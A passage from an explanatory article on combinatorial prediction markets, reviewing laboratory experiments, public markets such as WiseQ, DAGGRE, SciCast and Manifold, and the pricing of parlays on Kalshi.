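- a combinatorial call market, which collects orders and carries them out together;
- a combinatorial market maker;
- individuals working alone, each paid by a scoring rule;
- two formulas for pooling those individual reports.

In the smaller setting, three people forecast three yes-or-no variables, which have eight joint outcomes. In the larger one, six people forecast eight variables, which have 256. Each person had different information, and only a few of the variables were related. In the larger setting, simple markets produce eight prices, while a full joint forecast needs 255 numbers, more than 40 per person.

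Ledyard's chapter in a book edited by Hahn and Tetlock measures accuracy by Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance. This is the LMSR distance described earlier with b = 1, so a perfect forecast scores zero. Polk and colleagues reported that both combinatorial mechanisms beat the ordinary market in early tests. Hanson later wrote that laboratory experiments had "confirmed feasibility and accuracy" for combinatorial markets of up to millions of numbers, although this experiment had at most 256 outcomes.

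A lower KL distance doesn't prove that traders revealed joint information, because KL distance counts errors in the marginals as well as in the dependence between variables. A combinatorial market could have a lower KL distance than simple markets by pricing the dependence, which simple markets can't do. It could also have a lower distance just because its marginals are better, since someone who trades with a market maker doesn't have to wait for a partner.

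The call market helps to separate these explanations because it lets people bet on combinations without a dealer. Its lead over the ordinary market is therefore better evidence that betting on combinations helps than the market maker's lead is. It isn't conclusive, because collecting orders into one moment also makes it easier to find a trading partner. The pooled reports are also a useful check, because if a formula can combine people's separate answers as accurately as a market does, trading hasn't improved accuracy.

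### Three coins in an unknown order

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues ran a second experiment, described in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (2008) and published in 2010. It had fewer outcomes and smaller groups, with Caltech undergraduates forecasting coin tosses in groups of three.

In the simple setting, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw two to four tosses of that coin, and the group forecast another toss.

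The complex setting had three coins in a row, in a secret order. Coin X landed heads 20% of the time, and coins Y and Z each landed heads 40% of the time. X and Y matched two thirds of the time, compared with the 56% expected if they were independent, and Z was unrelated to both. Each student privately saw three, five or seven tosses of the whole row. The group then priced eight contracts, one for each possible result of another toss.

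Since Y and Z land heads equally often, a student can tell them apart only by noticing which one tends to match X. Here are the correct prices before anyone has seen a toss, and for two of the six possible orders (H is heads and T is tails):

| Result | Before any tosses | Order X, Y, Z | Order X, Z, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| HHT | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| HTH | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.080 |
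| THH | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| HTT | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| THT | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.213 |
| TTH | 0.138 | 0.213 | 0.160 |
| TTT | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Swapping Y and Z changes four prices by 5.3 cents each but leaves the marginal chance of heads at 20% in the first position and 40% in each of the others. Knowing which is Y and which is Z is therefore purely joint information.

Telling Y from Z is a small part of what the students could learn. Learning the whole order would improve the average log score by 0.094 nats over the forecast made before any tosses. About 0.076 of that comes from finding X, which changes the marginals, and the other 0.018 comes from telling Y from Z.

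It also takes many tosses to tell Y from Z. If the three students hold three, five and seven tosses, all 15 together would typically favor the true order over the one with Y and Z swapped by odds of only about three to one. Even a perfect market would therefore often have left the order of Y and Z uncertain.

### How the four methods did

Each group used two of four methods, for eight periods each:

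- **Double auction:** an order book for each contract.
- **Pari-mutuel betting:** as at a racetrack, the holders of winning tickets share the money that everyone has bet.
- **Market maker:** a logarithmic scoring rule like the LMSR, which opened with equal prices on all outcomes.
- **Iterated poll:** each student announces a probability for every outcome and sees the group's average. After five rounds, everyone receives the same payment, based on the log score of the final average.

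Healy and colleagues measured error as ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. They also counted how often each method beat the prior, the forecast a student could make before seeing any tosses. They ran each method for 32 periods in each setting, spread over four groups.

| Method | Error with two outcomes | Error with eight outcomes | Beat the prior with eight outcomes |
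|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% |
| Market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% |

With two outcomes, the double auction and the poll did about equally well and the market maker did worst. With eight outcomes, the double auction did worst, with a significantly larger error than the market maker (p = 0.002) and the poll (p < 0.001). The poll did better than the market maker, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.32).

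These p-values treat the 32 periods as separate observations, although they all came from the same four groups of three students. This probably doesn't matter much, because the gap between the double auction and the poll is large, but one confused student could have affected eight periods in a row.

All four methods were also inaccurate in absolute terms. The full-information forecast is never more than 0.29 from the prior, even when measured by the sum of absolute differences, which is larger than the ℓ2 distance. With eight outcomes, even the poll's average error was 0.418, so a student who ignored every toss and announced the prior would have beaten all four methods on average. With two outcomes, each method beat the prior in only 36% to 41% of periods, so the double auction did well only relative to the other methods.

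The prices were too inaccurate to show whether anyone had distinguished Y from Z. An ℓ2 error of 0.418 over eight contracts means prices were off by at least five cents on average, which is about as large as the whole effect of swapping the two coins.

Healy and colleagues also checked whether prices at least moved in the right direction. Six of the eight prices should move away from the prior as students learn about the order. On average, 3.97 of the six moved correctly in the poll, 3.70 in pari-mutuel betting, 3.69 with the market maker and 3.03 in the double auction, which is no better than guessing.

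### Why the double auction did badly

Anyone who understood the setup could price two of the contracts without private information, because three tails has a 32% chance and three heads a 5.3% chance whatever the order of the coins. Yet the double auction's prices for these two contracts were further off than those of any other method. Students traded both often. The contract on three tails drew 27% of all double-auction trades, and the one on three heads drew 12%.

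Healy and colleagues call a set of prices "confused" if no mixture of the possible orders could justify it. Such prices fail the convex hull test from the section on arbitrage, with the six orders' price lists as the corners. Confused prices can still add up to $1, and then no trade guarantees a profit. With eight outcomes, prices were confused in every period under every method.

The researchers attribute the double auction's failure to thin markets. The complex setting had more contracts, but trades in the double auction fell from 5.0 to 2.6 a minute. The two busiest contracts accounted for 46% of the trades and the two quietest for 8%. Students spread their attention more evenly with the market maker, and its errors were larger in periods when trading was concentrated in a few contracts.

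They give three other reasons why the poll did well:

- **Students had little reason to mislead each other.** Everyone in the poll earned the same amount, so a misleading report hurt the person who made it. Healy and colleagues counted students who first moved the forecast away from the full-information one and later moved it back. There were 14 in the double auction, 12 in pari-mutuel betting, 5 with the market maker and 3 in the poll.
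- **Taking part paid.** The poll and the market maker were subsidized, at an average of 35 cents per student per period with eight outcomes. In the double auction and the pari-mutuel, one student's gain was another's loss, and nobody placed a bet in 9 of the 32 pari-mutuel periods.
- **Averaging diluted bad reports.** With eight outcomes, the last report in the poll was worse than average in 21 periods, but the group's final forecast was worse than average in only 8. With the market maker, whoever trades last sets the final price.

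Students in the poll who expect everyone else's reports to be meaningless have no reason to take care over their own, and Healy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a possible equilibrium. The poll is also practical only because a few students each state eight probabilities. Stating 256 probabilities five times would be impractical, whereas a trader with a market maker can change one conditional probability and leave the rest alone.

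### Do the verdicts conflict?

Hanson's summary sounds much more favorable than that of Healy and colleagues, even though Ledyard worked on both experiments. Much of the difference comes from the comparisons each experiment made. Polk and colleagues compared combinatorial markets with an ordinary market and found that the combinatorial markets did better. Healy and colleagues gave the double auction a contract on every joint outcome, so traders could express any belief about the coins, and added a poll that needs no trading. In both experiments, a combinatorial market maker did better than order books when there were many outcomes. The remaining disagreement is about whether a small group should trade or simply answer questions.

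Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) had people price a single asset and found that double-auction prices were more accurate than call-market prices or the mean or median of individual estimates. Healy and colleagues similarly found that the double auction did as well as any other mechanism they tested when there were two outcomes. Order books seem to work reasonably well for pooling information about one quantity, but poorly for many combinations with few traders.

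Later laboratory work gives less reason to expect that markets with a contract on every outcome will pool traders' information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which reports an experiment with AI traders, credits Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder with one of the first such studies of people, in 1988. Their traders pooled their information in some environments, including one with a complete set of contracts, but not in others. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* describes a failed attempt to replicate the finding that markets pool information, followed by a new treatment in which they did.

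Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, also used a complete set of contracts but gave traders more complicated hints. Sometimes all the traders had the same beliefs about the contracts although their hints differed, much like Ann and Ben, who both valued the match contract at $0.50. The researchers found little evidence that prices pooled the hints. A complete set of contracts lets traders express joint information, but they still have to work out what other traders' bids imply.

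The review in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* also describes a 2024 experiment that confirmed the earlier theory that prices can be wrong even with separable contracts when traders dislike not knowing the probabilities. A stricter class of contract, called strongly separable, solved the problem.

Walter Powell, Hanson, Kathryn Laskey and Charles Twardy published another experimental study of combinatorial markets in 2013, but most newer experiments study simpler markets. In *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) placed traders with different information in two separate markets and added intermediaries who had no information of their own but could trade in both, much like the arbitrageurs described earlier. Both markets covered the same uncertain state, so the experiment tests whether information can travel between markets,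 not whether traders can price combinations of events.

### From the laboratory to real markets

A market of three students is far smaller than one on a presidential election, but it may be a fair model of a market on one unusual combination, which might attract only a handful of people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to trade on 147 questions through either an order book or an LMSR market maker. The LMSR was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders or soon after a question opened. This supports the claim that market makers help when trading is thin, but each forecast was about a single question, so the results are not evidence about correlations.

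Students knew how the experimenters had produced the hints, so they could trust that another student's trade might contain real information, which traders in an election market often can't do.

The coin experiment is a harsher test in another respect. To learn that Y was in the second position, a student had to infer a correlation from a few coin tosses and then turn it into eight probabilities. Someone who has studied two states for years already knows that they tend to vote the same way. The experiment's poor prices may therefore be due to students' difficulty in calculating probabilities, and real traders with joint information might do better.

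A cleaner experiment would separate these skills from the market's performance. The experimenters could tell everyone the marginals and give private hints only about the link between events, such as that two coins match 84% of the time. Any improvement over the product of the marginals would then have to come from joint information. Asking each student for a forecast before trading would show how much of that information the students understood and how much never reached prices.

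## What did combinatorial markets open to the public reveal?

Unlike laboratory experiments with students, public markets can draw on people who already know something about the events. Since 2010, researchers and hobbyists have run several public markets that let people bet on combinations of events. Many traders placed such bets, and software kept the prices roughly or exactly consistent. It is much less clear whether the bets made prices reflect information about how the events were related. The best evidence comes from a market on the 2012 US elections, but it depends partly on correlations that the organizers assumed before anyone traded.

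### Yahoo's basketball game

Yahoo launched Predictalot, a free game played with points, for the 2010 US college basketball tournament. In *announcing Predictalot! (and we mean alot)*, Pennock (2010) invited players to bet on any of hundreds of millions of propositions, such as "Duke will advance further than UNC". Yahoo ran the game again for the 2011 tournament and for world cups in soccer and cricket. Dudík and colleagues report that it attracted thousands of fans.

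Kroer and colleagues later replayed trades from the 2010 game and counted 93,036 bets. About 56% were on who would win a match or how far a team, or any team from a group, would advance. At least another 24% were on comparisons or totals of several teams' results. Half of these compared the number of wins by two teams or two conferences, and others combined two such comparisons or were on the number of upsets in a round.

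Yahoo estimated its prices from a random sample of possible tournaments. Decision Science News (2010) explained that a large bet on Duke to win the title therefore automatically raised Duke's odds in the first round. The estimates grew more erratic during the tournament because the sampling method matched the market's probabilities less and less well. Yahoo also used separate samples for the price it quoted and the price it charged, so that players couldn't profit from sampling errors. As a result, some players paid a price significantly different from the one they had just seen.

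Many of the links in a tournament follow from logic alone. Duke can't win the title without winning its first game, for example. The replay by Kroer and colleagues showed that enforcing such links improves forecasts. On the contracts that people had bought, the median gain from removing all the arbitrage instead of part of it was 9%. But the replay compared different ways of linking prices, so it didn't test whether the people who bet on Duke against UNC knew anything that a forecaster couldn't have worked out from each team's own prices.

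### The 2012 election market

Four Microsoft researchers ran a more carefully documented market, WiseQ, from September 16, 2012, until election day on November 6. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues describe it in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Each player received 1,400 points and could make 23 kinds of prediction about the presidential, Senate and governors' races, the jobs figures, and combinations of these. For example, a player could bet that Mitt Romney would win Ohio but lose the election, or that the Democrats would win an unbroken path of states from Canada to Mexico.

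Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 traded, and more than a third of these traders bet on a combination of races at least once. The paper's figures for each type of bet imply that about 490 of roughly 2,870 purchases, or 17%, were combinations. Players bought 514 different contracts, 261 of which had only one buyer. In an order book, most of those 261 bets would probably have had no one to take the other side.

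WiseQ used the market maker with automatic arbitrage described earlier, with 20,983 rules linking its prices. Some contradictions remained. Like LOPMM's, its formula for the opening price of a three-state contract could price winning all three states above winning two of them, and the automatic arbitrage would then have had to correct the price.

The formula for a new pair of states matters more for judging the results. If a and b are the party's prices in the two states, WiseQ set

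P(both) = (1 − ρ) × ab + ρ × min(a, b).

The organizers chose ρ, which is 0 when the states are independent and 1 when they are as closely related as the Fréchet bounds allow. For two states at $0.50, a ρ of 0.68 gives the $0.42 used in the two-state example. WiseQ's prices could therefore contain a strong correlation before anyone had bet.

### Did WiseQ's joint prices beat a benchmark?

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ with PredictWise, a forecasting site that combined polls, other markets and a statistical model. PredictWise forecast single states, so the researchers used its forecasts to calculate probabilities for pairs of states in two ways. The first treated the states as independent. The second ranked the states by Barack Obama's chances of winning them and assumed that he would win a state only if he also won every state ranked above it.

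Their example has Obama at 55% in state X and 40% in state Y. The middle column, added here, shows what WiseQ's opening formula would give with ρ at 0.5.

| Result | Independent | WiseQ's formula, ρ = 0.5 | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama wins both | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Obama wins only X | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Obama wins only Y | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Obama wins neither | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

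Across all 1,275 pairs of states (counting Washington, D.C.), WiseQ had a better average log score than either version of PredictWise, and its lead was larger than on single states. This encouraging result is the closest that any of these markets came to the added-information test, but it doesn't show that the traders supplied joint information, for three reasons.

- WiseQ's single-state prices were also more accurate than PredictWise's for most of the period, and better marginals improve a pair forecast even if they add nothing about dependence.
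- WiseQ's opening formula falls between the two benchmarks, which are both extreme. A market in which nobody traded would have started with a more believable correlation than either.
- All 1,275 pairs come from the same 51 results in one election, so they are far from 1,275 separate tests.

A fairer benchmark would have applied WiseQ's own ρ to PredictWise's single-state forecasts. Any lead in the pairs that better marginals didn't explain would then have come from the traders.

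WiseQ's prices on the morning of October 4, the day after the first presidential debate, show how much each candidate's chance of winning the presidency depended on the results in individual states. Romney's chance was 17% overall, but 41% if he won Ohio, 32% if he won Florida and 31% if he won Virginia. Obama's chance was about 90% if he won Ohio, 95% if he won Florida and 92% if he won Virginia. Together these prices imply that Obama had about a 77% chance of winning Ohio, 56% in Florida and 61% in Virginia.

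If the three states had been independent, Obama would have had a 26% chance of winning them all and Romney a 4% chance. WiseQ's prices put those chances at 36% and just over 11%. This difference would matter to a campaign deciding where to spend money. Obama then won all three states, so the results can't be used to judge the estimates for a Romney win in Ohio.

### Replaying the trades

Dudík and colleagues replayed the trades through markets with different settings to see what the traders contributed. The record contained only what each player paid, so they randomly picked a maximum that the player would have paid, between the actual price and $1.

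The linked design had better log scores than separate markets for the presidential races, the other races and the contracts that players had bought. On a score based on squared errors, it did better only for the Senate, House and governors' races, and separate markets did slightly better for the presidential races.

The researchers also used the replay to test how far each bet should have moved prices. This depends on the liquidity parameter b, and a higher b means each bet moves prices less. WiseQ started with b at 1,000, and the researchers later cut it to 500 and then 350. In the replay, the best value was about 3,000 for the presidential races and only about 20 for the other races. The opening presidential prices were so accurate that the bets could improve them little, and the market would have forecast better if each bet had moved prices less. In the Senate, House and governors' races,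 the opening prices were poor and the bets improved the forecast a great deal.

This improvement extended to bets on how many races a party would win, which depend on the relationships between races. But better single-race prices also improve a forecast of the total, so the gain isn't clear evidence of joint information. The market also did much worse than it could have with the same bets and a better choice of b.

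Players' returns are weak evidence in favor of combinations. The half of players with the highest returns put a larger share of their points into combination bets than the other half did. The best players also bet more on Senate, House and governors' races, and that pattern was more pronounced.

### DAGGRE and SciCast

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for two combinatorial markets at George Mason University, and Hanson worked on both. The first, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and covered foreign events. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, reports about 300 users a month and about 100 questions open at once. The Overcoming Bias post *At Loooooong Last* presents DAGGRE as the demonstration that Hanson's team never got to run in 2003, when the Pentagon canceled the Policy Analysis Market.

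For its first year, DAGGRE offered only ordinary questions. The Overcoming Bias post *Combo Markets, Live!* announced conditional forecasts after the 2012 election, so they were available for about DAGGRE's last half year. For example, a user could assume that Syria would use chemical weapons, then change the forecast chance that foreign armies would fight there.

Unlike WiseQ, DAGGRE kept every price exactly consistent, using a Bayesian network of the kind described earlier. But users could change the chance of one event given another only if the network already placed both in the same group of linked events. With a treewidth of about five, those groups were very small.

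SciCast, the successor, covered science and technology. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) named the American Association for the Advancement of Science among its partners. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* called for "nuanced conditional forecasts" on about 1,000 events a year from about 10,000 experts.

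SciCast drew 130,000 forecasts from 10,000 participants on 1,200 questions over 540 days, an average of 13 per person and 108 per question (Twardy 2018, *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*). It also relaxed DAGGRE's main restriction by letting users add new links between questions, though they had to place a larger bet if a link would slow the computation (Laskey, Sun and colleagues 2018, *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*).

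Twardy's summary doesn't divide SciCast's 130,000 forecasts into conditional and ordinary ones, so the total doesn't show how often people made conditional forecasts, the feature that made SciCast different. The summary's accuracy figures, based on 619 completed questions, measure forecasts of the questions, not of the relationships between them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5, the average error was 0.3, and 0.1 when SciCast offered prizes for accuracy.

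A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If Syria never uses chemical weapons, nobody can score the forecast of what would follow. SciCast's records could still support a test, because the network immediately changed the prices of linked questions whenever one question settled. A researcher could check whether those changes moved prices closer to the eventual results, without needing anyone to trade on the news.

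### Linked markets on Manifold

On Manifold, which has no central engine for pricing combinations, users create ordinary markets whose outcomes overlap, and traders or bots push the prices toward consistency. For example, Bolton Bailey's 2024 election network linked markets on swing states, the electoral vote count and the winner. *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* describes the network's purpose but gives no accuracy score for its joint prices. The network shows that amateurs can build linked markets on an existing site, but not that those markets forecast joint outcomes well.

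Bailey now thinks that combinations of states suit the last few months of a campaign, and that uncertainty about the nominees matters more before then. In the 2026 post, Bailey also suggests bots to price the new markets. One would give each candidate a strength rating, as in chess, and trade on the odds the ratings imply for each matchup. Another would price markets on combinations of share prices with a version of the Black–Scholes model, a standard formula for valuing options.

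Bots like these would keep combinations priced even when few people traded them, but the joint prices would then contain the bot's assumptions. In this respect they would resemble WiseQ's opening prices. EvanDaniel's arbitrage bot instead carries bets between simple and complex versions of the same question. Replying to EvanDaniel, Bailey suggested that Manifold could let a market's creator split any answer into finer ones. "Vance wins" could then become "Vance beats Newsom" and "Vance beats someone else" without the need for a second, overlapping market.

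The post ends with the unsolved problem of how to learn about cause and effect from such markets. Prediction markets often cover events that happen only once, so nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Making a decision at random would help, but it would give up some of the benefit of knowing which choice is better. Bailey suggests looking for natural experiments instead. For example, rain on election day may affect who wins but has nothing to do with the candidates' policies, so a difference in later events between rainy and dry election days might reveal something about the effect of the winner.

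Bots and traders keep linked prices consistent only when somebody notices the link. In the summer of 2024, one Manifold market on whether Donald Trump would be president on January 1, 2026, stood ten points higher than the markets on whether he would win the election. He almost certainly had to win to be president on that date, so the first price should have been lower. Traders had forgotten about the market, even though it had plenty of play money in it.

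### The vice-presidential market

In another Manifold market that summer, traders bet on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency with each possible running mate. The contracts were conditional, so traders got their money back, minus fees, on every candidate Harris didn't pick. The commentator Matt Yglesias cited the prices to argue that Harris should do more to win over Republicans who disliked Trump.

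One user had pushed the price for Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, down to 38%. Another user thought this implausible and spent 140 units of play money, worth 14 to 20 cents, to bring it back to 44%, Harris's overall chance. The second user expected to lose about three units in fees, less than half a cent. Manifold's politics newsletter then devoted four paragraphs to Whitmer as a viable choice and cited the market as evidence. That trade was still holding the price up when the newsletter came out.

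The newsletter's author agreed with the criticism and called the use of the market sloppy, explaining that he or she had already believed a Harris–Whitmer ticket had about those odds and cited the market because it happened to match. The author still defended some conditional markets, especially those whose condition is more than 25% likely and where the problem of confusing correlation with cause isn't too severe.

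A threshold like that makes sense because a trader who corrects a conditional price earns money only if the condition happens. Suppose an LMSR market maker with b = 100 prices a candidate at 38% and the right figure is 44%. Correcting the price earns the trader an average of 75 cents if Harris is certain to pick that candidate, but only about four cents if there is a 5% chance that she will. Manifold's fee could easily be larger than that.

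Traders could bet on a contract that pays if Harris picks a certain running mate and wins. Dividing its price by the chance of the pick would estimate her chance of winning with that running mate. But such contracts have low prices, and correcting those prices ties up money. If a contract costs $0.04 and should cost $0.02, a trader must pay $0.96 for a No contract and wait months to gain two cents on average. Dividing one small price by another also magnifies any error in them, as it does for electability.

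### Why is there so little evidence of joint information?

Thin trading is the most obvious explanation. An article quoted by Midas Oracle, a prediction market blog, called it an enduring problem for combinatorial markets. A market maker will always take the other side of a bet, but it doesn't add another person's judgment to the price. When only one person has traded a combination, its price depends partly on that person's view and partly on the formula that set the opening price. More than half of the contracts that WiseQ's players bought had only one trader.

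Play money is a weaker explanation. Most WiseQ players neither lost everything nor won a fortune, as might be expected if they had gambled worthless points on long shots to top the leaderboard. Pennock's lecture slides compare prices for 208 American football games on Tradesports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The two sets of prices had a correlation of 0.97 and were about equally good forecasts. But these were single events, which have many traders, and the lack of a real reward may matter more for an obscure combination.

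Payment rules also matter. DAGGRE gave away $3,000 a month in gift cards in proportion to users' activity, and a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that users could collect by betting on easy questions. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity caused dramatic spikes in the number of forecasts, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015, SciCast instead paid for accuracy, giving $2,250 to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135. Its error was much lower with prizes, but the questions may also have been easier or closer to being settled.

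The interface probably wasn't the main obstacle in WiseQ, because a third of its traders found a combination and understood it well enough to bet on it. DAGGRE's interface was more restrictive and blocked many conditional forecasts. On Manifold, users who want to bet on a combination have to find a market that someone else has created.

Nine of the twelve most popular combinations in WiseQ were bets that one party would win everything named, such as Virginia and Wisconsin, or Ohio and the presidency. Traders can want such a bet without having a view on correlation. Suppose contracts on two states cost $0.50 each, the market treats the states as independent, and a trader thinks the party has a 60% chance in each. The trader's expected return on a single-state contract is 20%. A contract on both states costs $0.25. If the trader also thinks the states are independent, it is worth $0.36 to them,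 for an expected return of 44%.

A bet that the same party would win two states, whichever party that was, would have expressed only joint information. WiseQ offered this bet, but it isn't among the twelve.

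## Do parlay prices reveal joint probabilities?

The bets that WiseQ's players liked best, on one party winning everything named, were parlays. A parlay pays only if every one of several events, called its legs, happens. Real-money exchanges now sell them too. Kalshi, which calls them combos, introduced them in September 2025. In February 2026 they made up nearly a fifth of its Super Bowl trading, according to Bank of America estimates in Fortune (2026). On the first full weekend of the NFL season in September 2026, they made up 61% of its trading, or $2.97 billion of $4.89 billion, according to calculations in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026). Polymarket opened parlays to all users of its US exchange on August 21, 2026, according to *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026).

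These totals count every contract as $1, whatever the buyer paid for it. In InGame's example, a $1 stake at 1% odds counts as $100 of volume because the seller puts up the other $99. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a record Saturday later that month, long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion in volume, though buyers staked only $4.1 million on them. Those buyers therefore paid, on average, about a third of a cent for each dollar they could win.

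Even so, people now bet on combinations far more often than they did in any of the earlier public markets. Moshrefi and colleagues, who designed LOPMM, counted 11.4 million parlay trades on Kalshi in one week of September 2026, spread across 5.76 million different parlays, or about two trades each. Too few people trade a typical parlay for a crowd to set its price, so the information in that price depends mostly on the dealer who quoted it.

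### Asking dealers for a price

Parlays trade through a process called request for quote. Kalshi's *Request for Quote (RFQ)* page describes the steps:

1. A trader chooses the legs and the size of the bet. If nobody has traded that combination before, the exchange creates a market for it.
2. The exchange sends the request to all dealers.
3. Each dealer can answer with two prices, a bid for Yes and a bid for No. Dealers can't see each other's answers.
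4. The trader can accept one side of the best quote.
5. The dealer has three seconds to confirm. One second later, the exchange puts both orders on the public order book, where they normally match.

Suppose a dealer thinks a parlay has a 42% chance of paying. The dealer might bid $0.36 for Yes and $0.52 for No, which amounts to offering Yes at $0.48. The public sees a trade at $0.48 if a trader accepts that offer, and nothing otherwise.

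US rules bar the exchanges from taking a side in these trades, so other firms do. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) lists quantitative trading firms, hedge funds and Kalshi Trading, an affiliate of the exchange, among Kalshi's dealers.

Before it offered parlays, Kalshi (2024) defended the process in a letter to its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kalshi argued that trades would still pass through the public order book, where anyone would have 15 seconds to post a better price. For parlays, that window is one second, and the book is usually empty. *Of Course Parlay Traders Are Getting Destroyed*, a post by the founder of the trading-tools company Quantcha, reports that fewer than 1% of the open parlays that had traded had any orders waiting, and none had orders on both sides.

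### Quotes that no probability could produce

*ParlayMarket* found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices on Kalshi averaged 11.89 cents across 549 parlays, compared with 5.12 cents for 999 single-event markets with a similar number of contracts outstanding. Parlays with only two legs had the widest gap, about 24 cents, even after the researchers combined the best bid and the best offer from different dealers. A 24-cent gap covers almost half the range that the Fréchet bounds allow for two events at 50% each.

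The researchers also requested prices for 33 two-leg parlays, each pairing a basketball game with a tennis match. These events are close to independent, so a fair price is the product of the two leg prices. All 33 quotes were above the product, and 13 were above the Fréchet upper bound, which is the price of the cheaper leg. In the worst case, one leg cost 82 cents and the other 14, and the best offer for the parlay was 80 cents.

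The tennis contract is a better buy than that parlay, since it costs 14 cents and pays whenever the parlay would. Selling the parlay at 80 cents and buying the tennis contract at 14 would guarantee a profit of 66 cents, but 80 cents is the price at which the dealer sells. A seller receives the dealer's bid, which may be well under 14 cents, and InGame notes that most Kalshi users can only buy the Yes side of a parlay. A rival dealer could offer the parlay at 70 cents and hedge with the tennis contract, but would still have to find a buyer at that price.

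The 33 quotes come from three basketball contracts paired with the same eleven tennis contracts, so they are a small sample. The 13 violations involve only six of the tennis contracts, but outdated tennis prices can't explain them all. The quotes that included the 14-cent tennis contract would be fair only if it were worth 98 cents in one parlay, 42 in another and 83 in the third. Dealers may have asked a high price for bets they didn't want. An offer that nobody accepts costs a dealer nothing, so it's weak evidence of what the dealer believes.

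### Prices that buyers accepted

Completed trades are better evidence. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 12,639 Kalshi parlays from April 29 to May 13, 2026, whose legs were bets on the winners of different games. Moshrefi divided each parlay's price by the product of its leg prices, using the latest trade in each leg, no more than five minutes old. The study included only legs with 30 to 240 minutes left to trade, a period in which single-game prices closely matched actual win rates.

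| Number of legs | Median parlay price ÷ product of leg prices |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

Short parlays cost almost exactly the product, and long ones cost more. The figure for eleven legs rests on fewer than 70 trades.

Moshrefi also found that parlays that cost 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those that cost 40 cents won about 30%. These win rates are hard to reconcile with the table. A 30-cent parlay probably has only a few legs, and short parlays cost about the same as the product of their leg prices. If the leg prices were accurate, 30-cent parlays should have won about 30% of the time.

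Moshrefi attributes the shortfall to dealers' mark-up. Bad luck could also have contributed, because thousands of parlays depended on the same two weeks of games and one upset can make many of them lose. Buyers may also have favored teams whose single-game prices were slightly too high, even though prices were accurate on average.

Neither result measures how much dealers know about correlation. When the legs are in different games, a dealer should start from the product of the legs' prices, whatever they know about correlations, and anything extra is a mark-up. Cross-game parlays therefore show how large the mark-up is when there is no joint information to price.

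### Where the mark-up comes from

Moshrefi lists three possible causes that the data can't separate: fees, compensation for the dealer's capital and risk, and demand from people who want lottery-like payoffs. Kalshi's own fees are an unlikely cause because the prices in the study exclude the buyer's fee, and Tupikova reports that Kalshi charged dealers nothing on parlays until August 2026, three months after the sample ends.

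The capital that dealers must lock up could explain why the mark-up grows with the number of legs. Quantcha points out that dealers must put up the full possible payout and can't use contracts on the legs to reduce it. A dealer who sells a parlay for one cent must lock up another 99 cents. If the dealer charges a tenth of a cent for that, the parlay's price rises by 10%. At the same rate, the price of a 30-cent parlay rises by only about a quarter of one percent.

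Since a trader can accept only the best quote, the dealer who wins the trade tends to be one who underestimated the parlay's chances more than its rivals did. Careful dealers also raise every price to allow for this.

Competition should limit the mark-up. ON360 reports that one dealer, Leonidas Mastrokostas, has argued that buyers lose less because so many dealers compete. *ParlayMarket* found an average of 4.5 quotes per parlay, but combining the best bid and the best offer from different dealers narrowed the gap between bid and offer by only 0.19 cents. The researchers took this as a sign of limited competition, though the comparison doesn't show how wide the gap would be with fewer dealers.

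Buyers risked about $800 million on Kalshi parlays in the first four months of 2026 and lost $117 million, or about 15%, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*. The newsletter Predicted, reporting the same analysis by Sportico, says that about $82 million of the losses went to dealers and $35 million to Kalshi in fees. New Jersey's sportsbooks kept 19.2% of parlay stakes in 2025, so Kalshi looks slightly cheaper. But according to ON360, Gambling Insider argues that loss figures for Kalshi can mix ordinary buyers with sophisticated traders who bet against parlays, and that buyers alone lose at least as much as they would at sportsbooks, even before fees.

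### Why people buy parlays

Dealers could learn more from these buyers' bets if more of the buyers knew something about how events are related. In *Compounding an Edge?*, Whelan (2026) asks whether long parlays make sense even for people who can spot good bets. Whelan assumes a risk-averse bettor who believes every leg is slightly underpriced and chooses a single number of legs.

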